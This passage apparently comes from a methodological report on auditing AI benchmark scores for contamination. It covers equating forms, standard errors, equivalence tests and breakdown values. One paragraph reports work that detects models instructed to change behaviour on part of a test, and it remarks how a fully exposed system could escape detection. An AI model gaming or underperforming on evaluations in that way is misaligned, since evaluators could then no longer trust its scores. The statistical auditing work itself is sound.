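The names of the three dimensions are less certain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal dimension. As the table shows, the grouping matches the scoring method exactly, so some of what looks like a separate tendency may come from differences between judges. Desai and colleagues similarly found that shared format often mattered more than shared concept. Telling separate tendencies apart from judge differences would require scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge.

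Safety scores near the ceiling cause another problem. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter IRT models to six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 AI models each. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of the 77 AI models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. Their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which the researchers take as evidence that IRT can distinguish AI models that raw scores can't.

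When models answer almost every prompt safely, a large difference in estimated ability can come from very few answers. Suppose one model fails 1 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 2. In a Rasch model with equally difficult items, the extra failure lowers the estimated ability by 0.7 units, as much as a drop from 67% to 50% safe answers would. An auditor who compares abilities instead of scores could mistake a single unlucky answer for a large gap between the models.

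Spagliardi and colleagues checked their method on ten models left out of each calibration, and a small selection of items usually reproduced the full benchmark's ranking well. That supports using IRT to shorten a test, but it is only weak evidence that scores can be converted accurately between forms. If the auditor misjudges the audit form's difficulty by 5 points, every model's converted score shifts by about the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

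Calibrated items allow another check on the audited system. A *person-fit statistic* measures how surprising an examinee's pattern of answers is, given its overall ability. For example, a system that memorized 20 of the hardest official items might pass those while failing much easier ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic to look for models that change their behavior on only part of a test. The statistic caught at least 80% of the cases in which they had instructed a model to do this, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A system that has seen the whole official form would probably escape detection, because its answers would look like those of a more capable system.

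### The standard error of equating

A conversion calculated from a different set of reference models would have come out slightly differently. The *standard error of equating* is the standard deviation of the converted score, at a given audit score, over many such sets. For linear equating with n unrelated examinees who take both forms, and with normally distributed scores, it is approximately

standard error = official SD × √[(1 − r) × (2 + (1 + r) × z²) / n]

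where r is the correlation between the two forms and z is the number of SDs between the audit score and the audit mean. With the SDs from the earlier example, a correlation of 0.9 and 20 reference models, the results are:

| Audit score | z | Converted score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 81.6 | 1.5 |
| 98 | 2 | 96.0 | 2.6 |

The error at the top of the score range, where the audited system often scores, is more than double the error at the average score. Benton and Carroll also stress checking the standard error at the scores where the conversion will be used. The average error over the whole scale can be small even when the error at those scores is large.

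The equating error adds to the audited system's own sampling error. For the system that scored 90 and 80, with 200 independent items on each form, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 14.5 points around the 8.4-point estimate of inflation. Adding the equating error widens it to about 1.6 to 15.2. If the 20 reference models come from four families of five models each, and gaps within a family correlate at 0.5, the equating error at 80 rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points and the interval widens to about 0.4 to 16.4. It would include zero only if the auditor had other sources of error to add.

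For more complicated conversions there may be no convenient formula, but the auditor can *bootstrap* the error by repeating the analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw model families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and include all the reference models in each family drawn.
2. Draw items with replacement from each part of the specification, keeping mirror items with their official items and all versions of a template together.
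3. Recalculate the scores of the reference models and the audited system on the drawn items.
4. Repeat the whole conversion, including any calibration and smoothing, and record the audited system's remaining gap.
5. Do this about 2,000 times. The SD of the recorded gaps is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

In step 3, the reference models and the audited system must get the same drawn items. If a draw contains hard audit items, all the audit scores fall and the conversion corrects for it. The remaining variation comes from items that suit the audited system better or worse than the reference models. Drawing items separately for the audited system would count ordinary differences in difficulty as error and make the interval too wide.

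IRT calibrations need priors in every bootstrap round, because a resampled group may contain an item that every model passes. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few families. Four families can produce only 35 different combinations, and the interval tends to be too narrow. In that case it is safer to calculate the form difference for each family and use the spread between families, as in the earlier example with four clean families.

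Resampling can't reveal inflation that all the reference models share, so in that case the bootstrap will put a narrow interval around the wrong conversion.

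## Testing whether two short forms are equivalent

An auditor who wants to skip the conversion and treat two forms as equal needs evidence that any difference between them is too small to matter. Short forms are tempting because 100 items cost far less to write than 1,000, but two short forms rarely provide that evidence, even when they look equally hard.

### Why a non-significant difference isn't enough

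Suppose a clean reference model scores 70% on a 100-item official form and 67% on a 100-item audit form. The 95% interval around the 3-point difference runs from about −10 to 16 points. It includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But if the audit form were 10 points harder for this model, a significance test with this many items would still miss the difference about two times in three.

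If two forms count as equivalent whenever their scores don't differ significantly, worse data make equivalence easier to find. With 20 items per form, even a 25-point difference usually wouldn't be significant. Large samples create the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which used more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that at this scale even an effect far too small to matter would be significant.

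The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles based the claim on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

Lakens recommends the *two one-sided tests* procedure (TOST), which comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The auditor first chooses an equivalence margin, δ, the largest difference between forms that they will treat as negligible. If D is the official score minus the audit score and SE is its standard error, the two tests are

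lower test: (D + δ) / SE must be above 1.645

upper test: (D − δ) / SE must be below −1.645

The lower test rules out an audit form that is easier by δ or more, and the upper test rules out one that is harder by δ or more. The forms count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. (With small samples, a slightly larger number from the t-distribution replaces 1.645.)

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval around D lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The true difference can't be beyond both limits at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

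A difference can be both statistically significant and negligible, so the auditor should report whether it is significant and whether it is negligible. The table shows the four possible combinations for a model that scores about 70%, with a 5-point margin.

| Items per form | Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −0.8 to 2.8 | equivalent, no significant difference |
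| 5,000 | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 4.8 | equivalent, but significantly different |
| 5,000 | 8 | 6.5 to 9.5 | 6.2 to 9.8 | significantly different, not shown equivalent |
| 100 | 3 | −7.7 to 13.7 | −9.7 to 15.7 | undetermined |

If the auditor has already used these data to convert the scores, the conversion itself makes the average difference about zero. Testing the converted scores therefore requires new data.

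### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a regulator will act on inflation of 5 points or more, and the auditor plans to report any score gap above 8 points. If the audit form is less than 3 points harder, then, ignoring sampling error, a system with under 5 points of inflation will have a gap below 8 points and won't be reported. So the margin for a harder audit form is 3 points.

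The lower margin can differ from the upper one. An audit form that is 5 points easier would miss a system with 13 points of inflation, because the measured gap would be only 8. If the regulator accepts that risk, the margins are −5 and +3. An auditor who only needs to avoid false accusations can run the upper test alone, which needs about 28% fewer items for the same margin and power.

Some published equivalence margins are much better justified than others. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses 10 percentage points to compare two setups on 40 tasks, and acknowledges that its archived materials contain no outside rationale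 for this margin. The setups failed the test anyway, with estimated differences of −10.0 and −9.6 points under two ways of handling incomplete data.

Lakens suggests that psychologists with no practical or theoretical basis for choosing an equivalence margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This would be a bad rule for an audit. With 100 items per form, the margin would be about 19 points, so two forms could pass as equivalent even if they differed by more than any plausible inflation.

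The auditor should also fix the margin before seeing the data. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin could greatly change how many comparisons counted as equivalent.

Another option is to report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. This margin is the size of the difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 13.7 points in the last row of the table. Readers can then decide whether 13.7 points is small enough for their purposes. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, decline to set a universal margin because the acceptable difference depends on the application. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for margins that depend on the data.

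### How many items it takes

For a model with a true score of 70% on each of two independent 100-item forms, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 6.5 points. The 90% interval therefore extends 10.7 points either way, so it can't fit inside a 5-point margin even if the model gets the same score on both forms.

Lakens's formula for sample size, applied to pass rates, is

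items per form = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where p is the model's pass rate. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the forms don't differ at all.

| Items per form | 90% interval | Smallest margin with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10.7 points | 19 points |
| 200 | ±7.5 points | 13 points |
| 1,440 | ±2.8 points | 5 points |
| 9,000 | ±1.1 points | 2 points |

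These numbers are optimistic because forms by different writers are rarely equally difficult. If the audit form is really 2 points harder, 1,440 items per form give only about a 54% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with enough items for such a test. It has 2,400 logic puzzles in English and 2,400 in Korean, produced by the same generators with the same settings. For 12 models, the English score minus the Korean score ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, fixed in advance.

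That margin suits their purpose, because they also define their difficulty levels only to within 10 points. It would be too wide for an audit with an 8-point gap. If the puzzles behave like independent items, the 90% interval for the model with the 5-point difference runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points, so it would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

### Repeated runs, more models and paired items

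Repeated runs can replace extra items for some claims but not others. An auditor who asks only whether these two forms are equally hard for this model can treat the items as *fixed*. The only error then comes from variation between runs, and more runs shrink that error towards zero. An auditor who claims that their way of writing items produces equivalent forms must treat the items as a *sample*, because other items from the same process would have given a different result.

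Suppose the model's chance of success averages 70% across items, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The table shows the 90% interval around the difference between two 100-item forms.

| Runs of each form | Items fixed | Items sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.9 points | ±10.7 points |
| 10 | ±2.8 points | ±6.5 points |
| 100 | ±0.9 points | ±5.9 points |
| No limit | 0 | ±5.8 points |

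Averaging over many models has the same limit. If the share of models that solve an item has a standard deviation of 0.25 across items, the interval is still ±5.8 points however many models are averaged, because one form may by chance contain harder items than the other.

The fixed-item interval is right for correcting a score gap between the same two forms, at least for the reference model, but it doesn't cover a replacement form. When Choi and colleagues generated new puzzles with the same settings, accuracy stayed within the intended 20-point band in 20 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and fell outside it by up to 7 points in the other four.

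If the success rates of mirror items correlate at 0.7, the ±5.8 points are multiplied by √(1 − 0.7), which gives ±3.2. About 130 pairs would then give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 800 pairs would give the same chance of showing it within 2 points.

These benefits depend on combining pairs with many runs or many models. In a single run, chance hides most of the similarity between paired items, so the correlation between their results falls to about 0.2. The interval for 100 pairs is then ±9.5 points, barely narrower than for unpaired items. As with versions of one template, the analysis has to keep related items together.

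A paired test requires records that link results across the two forms. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points between two experimental conditions, based on the averages of only three runs. The paper has results for 5,000 individual items in each condition, but they weren't linked across conditions, which ruled out the stronger paired test it recommends. An auditor should save every answer with labels for the item, its mirror, the model and the run.

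### Safety Under Scaffolding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a good example of how to report equivalence tests. Gringras tested whether scaffolding, the software around an AI model, changes the model's measured safety. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts and answers them separately.

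Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. He also planned to check margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. He computed the 90% intervals by resampling whole test cases, keeping each case's results from all models and conditions together. This made the intervals for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds a third to a half narrower than treating the conditions as independent would have.

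Averaged over all the benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety rate by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but equivalent to zero within 2 points. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points. In Gringras's results for individual benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
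| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2, equivalent | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3, equivalent | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6, equivalent | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5, equivalent | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed the overall test partly because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. Even larger differences between models offset each other in the sycophancy result for map-reduce. The average change was close to zero, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.1 points that extended just past the equivalence margin, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

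Likewise, an audit form that is equivalent on average could still be 17 points harder for the audited system. The study compares testing conditions on the same items, so its intervals would be too narrow for forms with different items. Its reporting can still be copied directly, including the list of departures from the registered plan, such as a sixth model and a different main statistical method.

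### Are 60 items enough?

*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) argues that AI benchmarks could be as short as human intelligence tests, which would make parallel forms practical. The study used results from 591 language models to select about 60 questions from each of three benchmarks. The short forms had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 and correlated at about 0.90 with the full benchmarks.

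Those high figures depend on how much the models differ. Almost any test looks reliable when the models range from very weak to very strong, because the real differences between them are much larger than the measurement error. If the 591 models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reliability of 0.96 means a measurement error of 25 × √(1 − 0.96), or 5 points. Among frontier models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same form would have a reliability of 0.50.

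Even across all the models, an error of 5 points on each of two forms gives a 90% interval of ±11.6 points around the difference. With a reliability of 0.99, the interval would be ±5.8 points, still too wide to show that the forms are equivalent within a 5-point margin.

The correlation of 0.90 is even less reassuring. With the same spread of 25 points, predictions of a model's full score from its short-form score would typically be off by about 11 points. Measurement error in the short form doesn't explain a correlation this low, because a form with a reliability of 0.96 should correlate at about 0.98 with an error-free version of the same test. The selected questions may emphasize something different from the full benchmark, or the relationship between the two scores may be curved.

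Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, selected subsets of four benchmarks and checked how often each subset ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 10 questions, no selection method reached 80% agreement for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Reliably ranking models with similar scores often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the specialized methods. With 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters were unlikely to match the full benchmark's order.

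Even with 250 items, scores can depend on which items are chosen. In the worst case El Kady and colleagues report, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was 2.9 points across five subsets of about 250 image questions, compared with 0.8 points for subsets of about 1,000. The questions came in groups that shared a scenario, so there were fewer independent items than questions.

A 60-item form can separate a weak model from a strong one and can reveal very large score inflation. But an auditor can't show that two such forms are equivalent to within a few points without closely paired items and results from many runs or models.

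### What to test besides the average

Equal averages are only one part of being parallel. The other properties need their own margins, and which ones matter depends on the claim.

**Error variance.** For pass/fail decisions, the auditor can run both forms many times and compare how much the scores vary. Showing with 80% power that the two standard deviations are within 25% of each other takes about 170 runs of each form. This comparison covers only variation between runs, not variation from drawing different items.

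Lakens also describes equivalence tests for correlations. The useful version for an audit is one-sided and tests whether the correlation between forms exceeds some minimum. If the observed correlation is 0.95, showing that the true correlation exceeds 0.90 requires at least 24 unrelated models. The models should score close to the audited system, because models of very unequal ability would produce a high correlation even between rather different tests.

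The margin for the slope follows from the margin for scores. If the forms agree at 70 and the auditor accepts differences of up to 2 points anywhere between 50 and 90, the slope has to be between 0.9 and 1.1. An ordinary regression of audit scores on official scores underestimates the slope because the official scores contain error too.

Even perfectly parallel forms give different pass/fail results for some systems near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80, a system's true score is 83, and each form has an error standard deviation of 3 points, the system passes each form 84% of the time but gets the same result on both only 73% of the time. The auditor should therefore compare agreement between the forms with agreement between repeated administrations of the official form, allowing for the effect of new items.

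**Subgroups of models.** The auditor should repeat the main test for each model family, and for groups such as reasoning models. If the claim is that the forms are equivalent for every group, every group has to pass, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. But if five groups each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 60% more items.

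Picking out only the groups that passed requires a correction. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, 17% of the comparisons were equivalent before correction and 8% after, with one choice of margin. The forms may still be equally hard for a family that fails the test, since its interval may be too wide. The auditor should report the interval for each family, especially the families most similar to the audited system.

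## How much a difference between forms weakens the evidence of a score gap

Equivalence tests on short forms are often inconclusive, but the auditor still has to say whether the official score is inflated. To do that, the auditor estimates the difference between the forms, subtracts it from the score gap, and includes the uncertainty of both numbers in the result.

Suppose a system scores 85% on the official form and 77% on the audit form, and the 8-point gap has a standard error of 2.5 points. Clean reference models suggest that the audit form is 3 points harder, with a standard error of 1.5. Then

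estimated inflation = 8 − 3 = 5 points

standard error = √(2.5² + 1.5²) = 2.9 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or −0.7 to 10.7 points

An auditor who ignored the form difference would report 8 points of inflation, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.9, and would call it statistically significant. If the auditor knew that the form difference was exactly 3 points and subtracted it, the interval would run from 0.1 to 9.9. Uncertainty about the form difference lowers the bottom of the interval by only another 0.8 points, so most of the change comes from subtracting the 3 points.

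The formula assumes the two errors are independent. When the reference models and the audited system answer the same items, part of the error cancels. If the errors correlate at 0.4, the interval narrows to 0.4–9.6 points. The bootstrap described earlier accounts for this automatically.

PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, includes a similar term when it compares one round with another. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) explains how statisticians estimate this *link error* by rescaling the results, comparing each country's new average with its original one, and measuring how much the differences vary between countries. Testing more students doesn't remove this error, just as running the audited system more often doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the form difference.

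### The breakdown value

The *breakdown value* is the form difference at which a finding fails. In the example, the gap is 8 points and its margin of error is 4.9, so the finding of inflation fails if the audit form is 3.1 points harder. The auditor can calculate this value from the audited system's results alone, so a reader who distrusts the reference models can still use it. A developer who objects that the new test was harder has to argue that it was at least 3.1 points harder for this system.

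Each claim has its own breakdown value. The claim that inflation is at least 2 points fails at a form difference of 1.1, and the claim that it is at least 5 points fails even if the forms are equally hard.

An auditor should report the breakdown value next to the estimated form difference and its interval. Here the breakdown value is 3.1 points and the estimated difference is 3, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.9, so readers can see how fragile the finding is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each model, with both scores, the difference between them and the uncertainty of each number. The breakdown value would be a useful addition to that record.

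### Bounding the form difference without clean examinees

Sometimes there are no clean reference examinees, meaning models that could not have seen the test items. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the dates of 12 models with those of 11 benchmarks. For 9 of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the items.

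Models with inflated scores can still put an upper limit on the form difference. A model's gap is its inflation plus the form difference, and inflation is rarely negative. So if the form difference is the same for all models at the audited system's level, it can't be much larger than the smallest gap among them. If four such models have gaps of 2, 5, 6 and 9 points, the audit form is at most 2 points harder, ignoring sampling error. An audited system with a gap of 8 points would then have at least 6 points of inflation.

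The smallest of several noisy gaps is probably too small by chance, so it is safer to subtract the average gap of 5.5 points, which leaves 2.5. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), which presents a statistical test for contamination, uses similar reasoning. The paper notes that including contaminated models among the references only makes the test less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated.

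Another method uses the audited system as its own reference. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses a *control bank* of new, unpublished problems. One version of each problem stands in for the official item, and the others are rewrites made by the same rules as the audit items. The system has seen none of them, so exposure can't explain a score gap between the stand-ins and the rewrites.

The control gap may still differ from the form difference on the real test, because the auditor wrote the first versions and someone else wrote the official items. Opoku and Banahene therefore assume only that the two are within a chosen distance, ρ, of each other:

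|form difference − control gap| ≤ ρ

The interval for inflation then widens by ρ on each side. If the 3-point estimate in the example came from a control bank and ρ were 2 points, the interval would run from −2.7 to 12.7. With a gap of 12 points and the same standard errors, the interval would start at 3.3 before widening, so it would stay above zero for any ρ below 3.3 points.

The data can't determine ρ, so the auditor should choose several values in advance and report the result for each. If ρ is too small, the interval can often miss the true inflation. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits in which the control gap was off by 5 points, with 800 items in each bank. Their intervals contained the true inflation 44.5% of the time with ρ at 0, 93.1% of the time with ρ at 2.5 points, and nearly always with ρ at 5 points.

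The control gap also has its own sampling error. On 40 control questions in the style of ARC-Challenge, a science test, the small model SmolLM2-1.7B scored 8.8 points lower on the first versions than on the rewrites. Chance could explain this difference, but if the researchers had treated it as exact, they would have put the model's inflation on ARC-Challenge between 5 and 15 points. That finding disappeared when they included the uncertainty. When they scored the letter the model wrote instead of the probability it gave each option, the model did 8.8 points better on the first versions. The control bank and the audit therefore need the same scoring method.

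### Comparing the gaps of two systems

If the difference between forms affects both systems' gaps equally, it cancels when the auditor compares those gaps, but sampling error doesn't. If each gap has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gaps must be about 7 points apart before chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the slope between the forms isn't 1, the form difference doesn't cancel either. In this invented example, the scores of systems without inflation follow the line

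audit score = 1.25 × official score − 20

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Official score without inflation | 80 | 56 |
| Inflation | 6 | 2 |
| Published official score | 86 | 58 |
| Audit score | 80 | 50 |
| Score gap | 6 | 8 |

The audit form is 6 points harder than the other form for the weak system and equally hard for the strong one. The weak system's score gap is 2 points larger than the strong system's, but 6 points of that gap come from the harder form, so the weak system's score is 4 points less inflated.

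Real slopes can be steeper. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10. At that slope, two models whose official scores are 10 points apart have gaps that differ by about 7 points, even if neither model's score is inflated.

The remedy is to compare *residuals*. A system's residual is its official score minus the score predicted from its audit score by a line fitted to clean systems. In the table, the line predicts official scores of 80 and 56 from audit scores of 80 and 50, which gives the correct residuals of 6 and 2. Dekoninck and colleagues use a smooth curve instead of a line and bootstrap both the reference models and the items. For one Mistral model on GSM8K, they estimated 8.3 points of inflation, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5.

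A system's residual can understate its inflation if the system is included when fitting the line. Suppose ten systems have evenly spaced audit scores, and only the strongest is inflated, by 8 points. Including it pulls the line towards it and reduces its residual to 5.2 points. The auditor should leave the audited system out of the fit, although the line is then least certain for systems that score outside the range of the others. If the stronger reference systems are also more inflated, the line's predictions will include that inflation.

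A large residual can also come from a difference in what the two tests measure. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics test, a small model called Phi-2 had a residual of 36 points. They suspect the format was responsible, because GSM8K let models write out their reasoning and MathQA required them to choose an option immediately. A line fitted to other models' scores would not correct for this if Phi-2 depends more on written reasoning than those models do.

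### False alarms and missed inflation

Suppose an auditor ignores the difference in difficulty between forms and reports inflation whenever the score gap is above 4.9 points, which is 1.96 standard errors. An audit form that is too hard then leads to false alarms, and one that is too easy hides inflation.

| Audit form | Clean system reported as inflated | System with 8 points of inflation reported |
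|---|---|---|
| 3 points easier | 0.1% | 52% |
| Equally hard | 2.5% | 89% |
| 3 points harder | 22% | 99% |

An auditor who tested 20 clean systems with the harder form would probably report four or five of them as inflated. Subtracting an unbiased estimate of the form difference, with the earlier standard error of 1.5 points, brings the false-alarm rate back to 2.5%. The auditor would then detect 8 points of inflation 78% of the time.

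Guarding strictly against false alarms can make an audit nearly useless for detecting inflation. Opoku and Banahene report inflation only if the intervals for the raw gap and for inflation with ρ set to 2 points both exclude zero. They tested five small open models on 200 GSM8K and 200 ARC-Challenge items and reported inflation for none. But in simulated audits of the same size, their rule detected a 10-point advantage only 5% of the time for GSM8K and 11% for ARC-Challenge. Using only the raw-gap interval detected it at least 96% of the time. Their rule would need 800 items and a control bank of 200 problems to detect it in 58% of GSM8K audits.

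If the new form is easier than the original, it can also hide score inflation. In the GSM1k results, Zhang and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Claude models, scored higher on the new problems, which they took as a sign that GSM1k may be slightly easier. If it is, the gaps they report for other models are too small.

Opposite errors can also cancel within a single score. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) compares methods for removing the effects of contamination from a model's results. One method, LNE-blocking, suppressed the model's performance too much on some questions and left contamination in others. Its average gap was only 2.1 points, compared with 7.9 for another method with half as much of this error.

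Close copies of official items also hide score inflation, because part of the advantage from training on the official items carries over to the copies. Opoku and Banahene measured this by training four small models on 100 GSM8K test questions each. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. An audit with those rewrites would show a gap of only 6 points. One model gained 18 points on the exact wording and even more on the rewrites, so its gap was negative.

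They estimate that 76% of the advantage carried over, with an interval from 50% to 113%. An auditor can't simply scale up the gap to correct for this, because the right multiplier is too uncertain. The true advantage would be twice the gap if 50% carried over and about four times the gap at 76%, while at 100% there would be no gap, however large the advantage. The models were also small and the exposure was deliberate and concentrated, so the share could differ for a frontier model that saw a few solutions on the web. Dekoninck and colleagues found the same pattern in models they had contaminated, where their estimates of inflation were on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones.

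### Near a pass mark

Suppose the system that scored 85% on the official form and 77% on the audit form needs 80% to pass. If the audit form is 3 points harder, the audit score converts to exactly 80%. If the two forms also contribute equally to the gap's sampling error, the interval around the converted score runs from about 75.5% to 84.5%, so the auditor can't tell whether the system would still pass if its score weren't inflated.

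If the audit form were 3 points easier instead of 3 points harder, the same audit score would convert to 74, with an interval from 69.5 to 78.5, and the system would clearly fail. This 6-point change in the difference between forms determines whether the auditor can support a fail. With a pass mark of 70, the original estimate would support a pass, regardless of how inflated the official score was.

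### What recent public–private comparisons show

Several recent benchmarks compare public items with private ones, but often with statistics that don't measure the score gap between them. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a knowledge test in Greek, reports a correlation of 0.998 between models' average scores on its public and private parts, and concludes that the private part faithfully reflects performance on the public one. Adding 10 points to every public score would leave this correlation unchanged, so it can't reveal inflation that all the models share equally or a constant difference between the forms.

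*GIM* (2026) compares ability estimates from its public and private tasks for 47 model configurations. The correlation is about 0.97, and 95% of the differences are within roughly one standard error. This is good evidence that no single model has a large advantage on the public tasks. But if the makers estimated item difficulty from the same models, the comparison would miss inflation shared by all of them, as equating does.

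*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives an interval for how much each model's score changes when private datasets are included. In summarization, the change was significant for 30 of 39 models. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these changes, but the intervals don't distinguish score inflation from a difference in difficulty between the datasets.

### Is proof of equivalence necessary?

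A skeptic can argue that a score gap means nothing until someone proves the forms equivalent. The relevant difference between forms is the one the audited system would show without exposure, and nobody can observe it. Opoku and Banahene add that human difficulty ratings can't bound this difference, because it is specific to the model. One can instead assume that similar tests are equally hard. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) comes close to this when it suggests that a much higher score on a public benchmark than on a private one in the same domain means the model has "fooled" the public one.

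That assumption has failed badly before. Correcting for how the ImageNetV2 pictures were selected reduced the drop in scores from 11.7 points to 3.6. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Xiao and Cheng report that clean models scored about 21 points lower on items that had only been reworded.

A difference in difficulty between forms could account for most of GPT-4's 11.1-point gap on the part of TruthfulQA that Haimes and colleagues rebuilt. The margin of error in their difficulty check reached 8 points, and a difference of that size would leave only about 3 points of the gap. They nevertheless wrote that any statistically significant gap "must be explained by some form of evaluation gaming".

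Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't check forms they haven't seen. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which criticizes research on score inflation in American schools, objects that a much-cited 1991 study used unidentified tests in an unidentified district. A developer could raise the same objection to a secret audit form. The auditor can partly answer it by letting an independent expert inspect both forms, or by publishing the audit form once it is no longer in use.

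The auditor only needs to show that the difference in difficulty between the forms is smaller than the breakdown value, not that the forms are equally hard. If a gap is 30 points with a margin of error of 5, a difference in difficulty could explain it only if the audit form were 25 points harder for this system. That is very unlikely if clean models at the same level score only 1 to 5 points lower on the audit form, even though nobody has shown that the forms are equivalent. The comparison with clean models is essential because a large gap alone isn't enough, as the HellaSwag result shows.

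A *dose-response pattern*, in which score gaps grow with exposure, is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty between the forms. Xiao and Cheng reanalyzed models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on benchmark questions in different ways. For each trained model, the table shows how much larger the gap between original and reworded items was than in the clean model it started from.

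| Training | Average extra gap |
|---|---|
| Only the benchmark's ordinary training questions | −1.2 points |
| Test questions, one pass | 6.2 points |
| Test questions, lower learning rate | 11.4 points |
| Test questions, standard settings | 18.7 points |
| Test questions, higher learning rate | 22.6 points |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 points |

Every model came from one of two closely related clean models, so a fixed form difference can't explain why the gaps grew, although the first row is based on only two models. In a real audit, exposure is unknown and is often correlated with ability, so a slope other than 1 can produce a similar pattern. Evidence from real audits is also weaker. In the GSM1k study, the correlation between a model's gap and a measure of memorization was only 0.36. Haimes and colleagues found that, of three models, the one that most often reproduced hidden text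 from TruthfulQA had the smallest gap, but they note that three models are too few to draw a conclusion.

Using several forms helps because different forms are likely to have different faults. The reworded items did not reveal the problem with the models in the last row, which had memorized the rewording. But when Xiao and Cheng compared the reworded items with entirely new ones, the same models had an extra gap of 33.4 points. They also used both kinds of item to check 47 public models on four benchmarks. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on both comparisons.

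Suppose four unrelated teams each write an audit form, and a system's gaps are 7, 9, 6 and 10 points. The average is 8, with a standard error of 0.9 from the variation between forms. All four gaps use the same official score, so its sampling error doesn't average out. If that error is 1.8 points, the interval for the average gap runs from about 4 to 12. The breakdown value is then about 4 points, and it applies to the average difficulty of all four forms. One unusually hard form can't produce the finding, but a fault shared by all the teams still can, such as writing items with less round numbers than the official ones.
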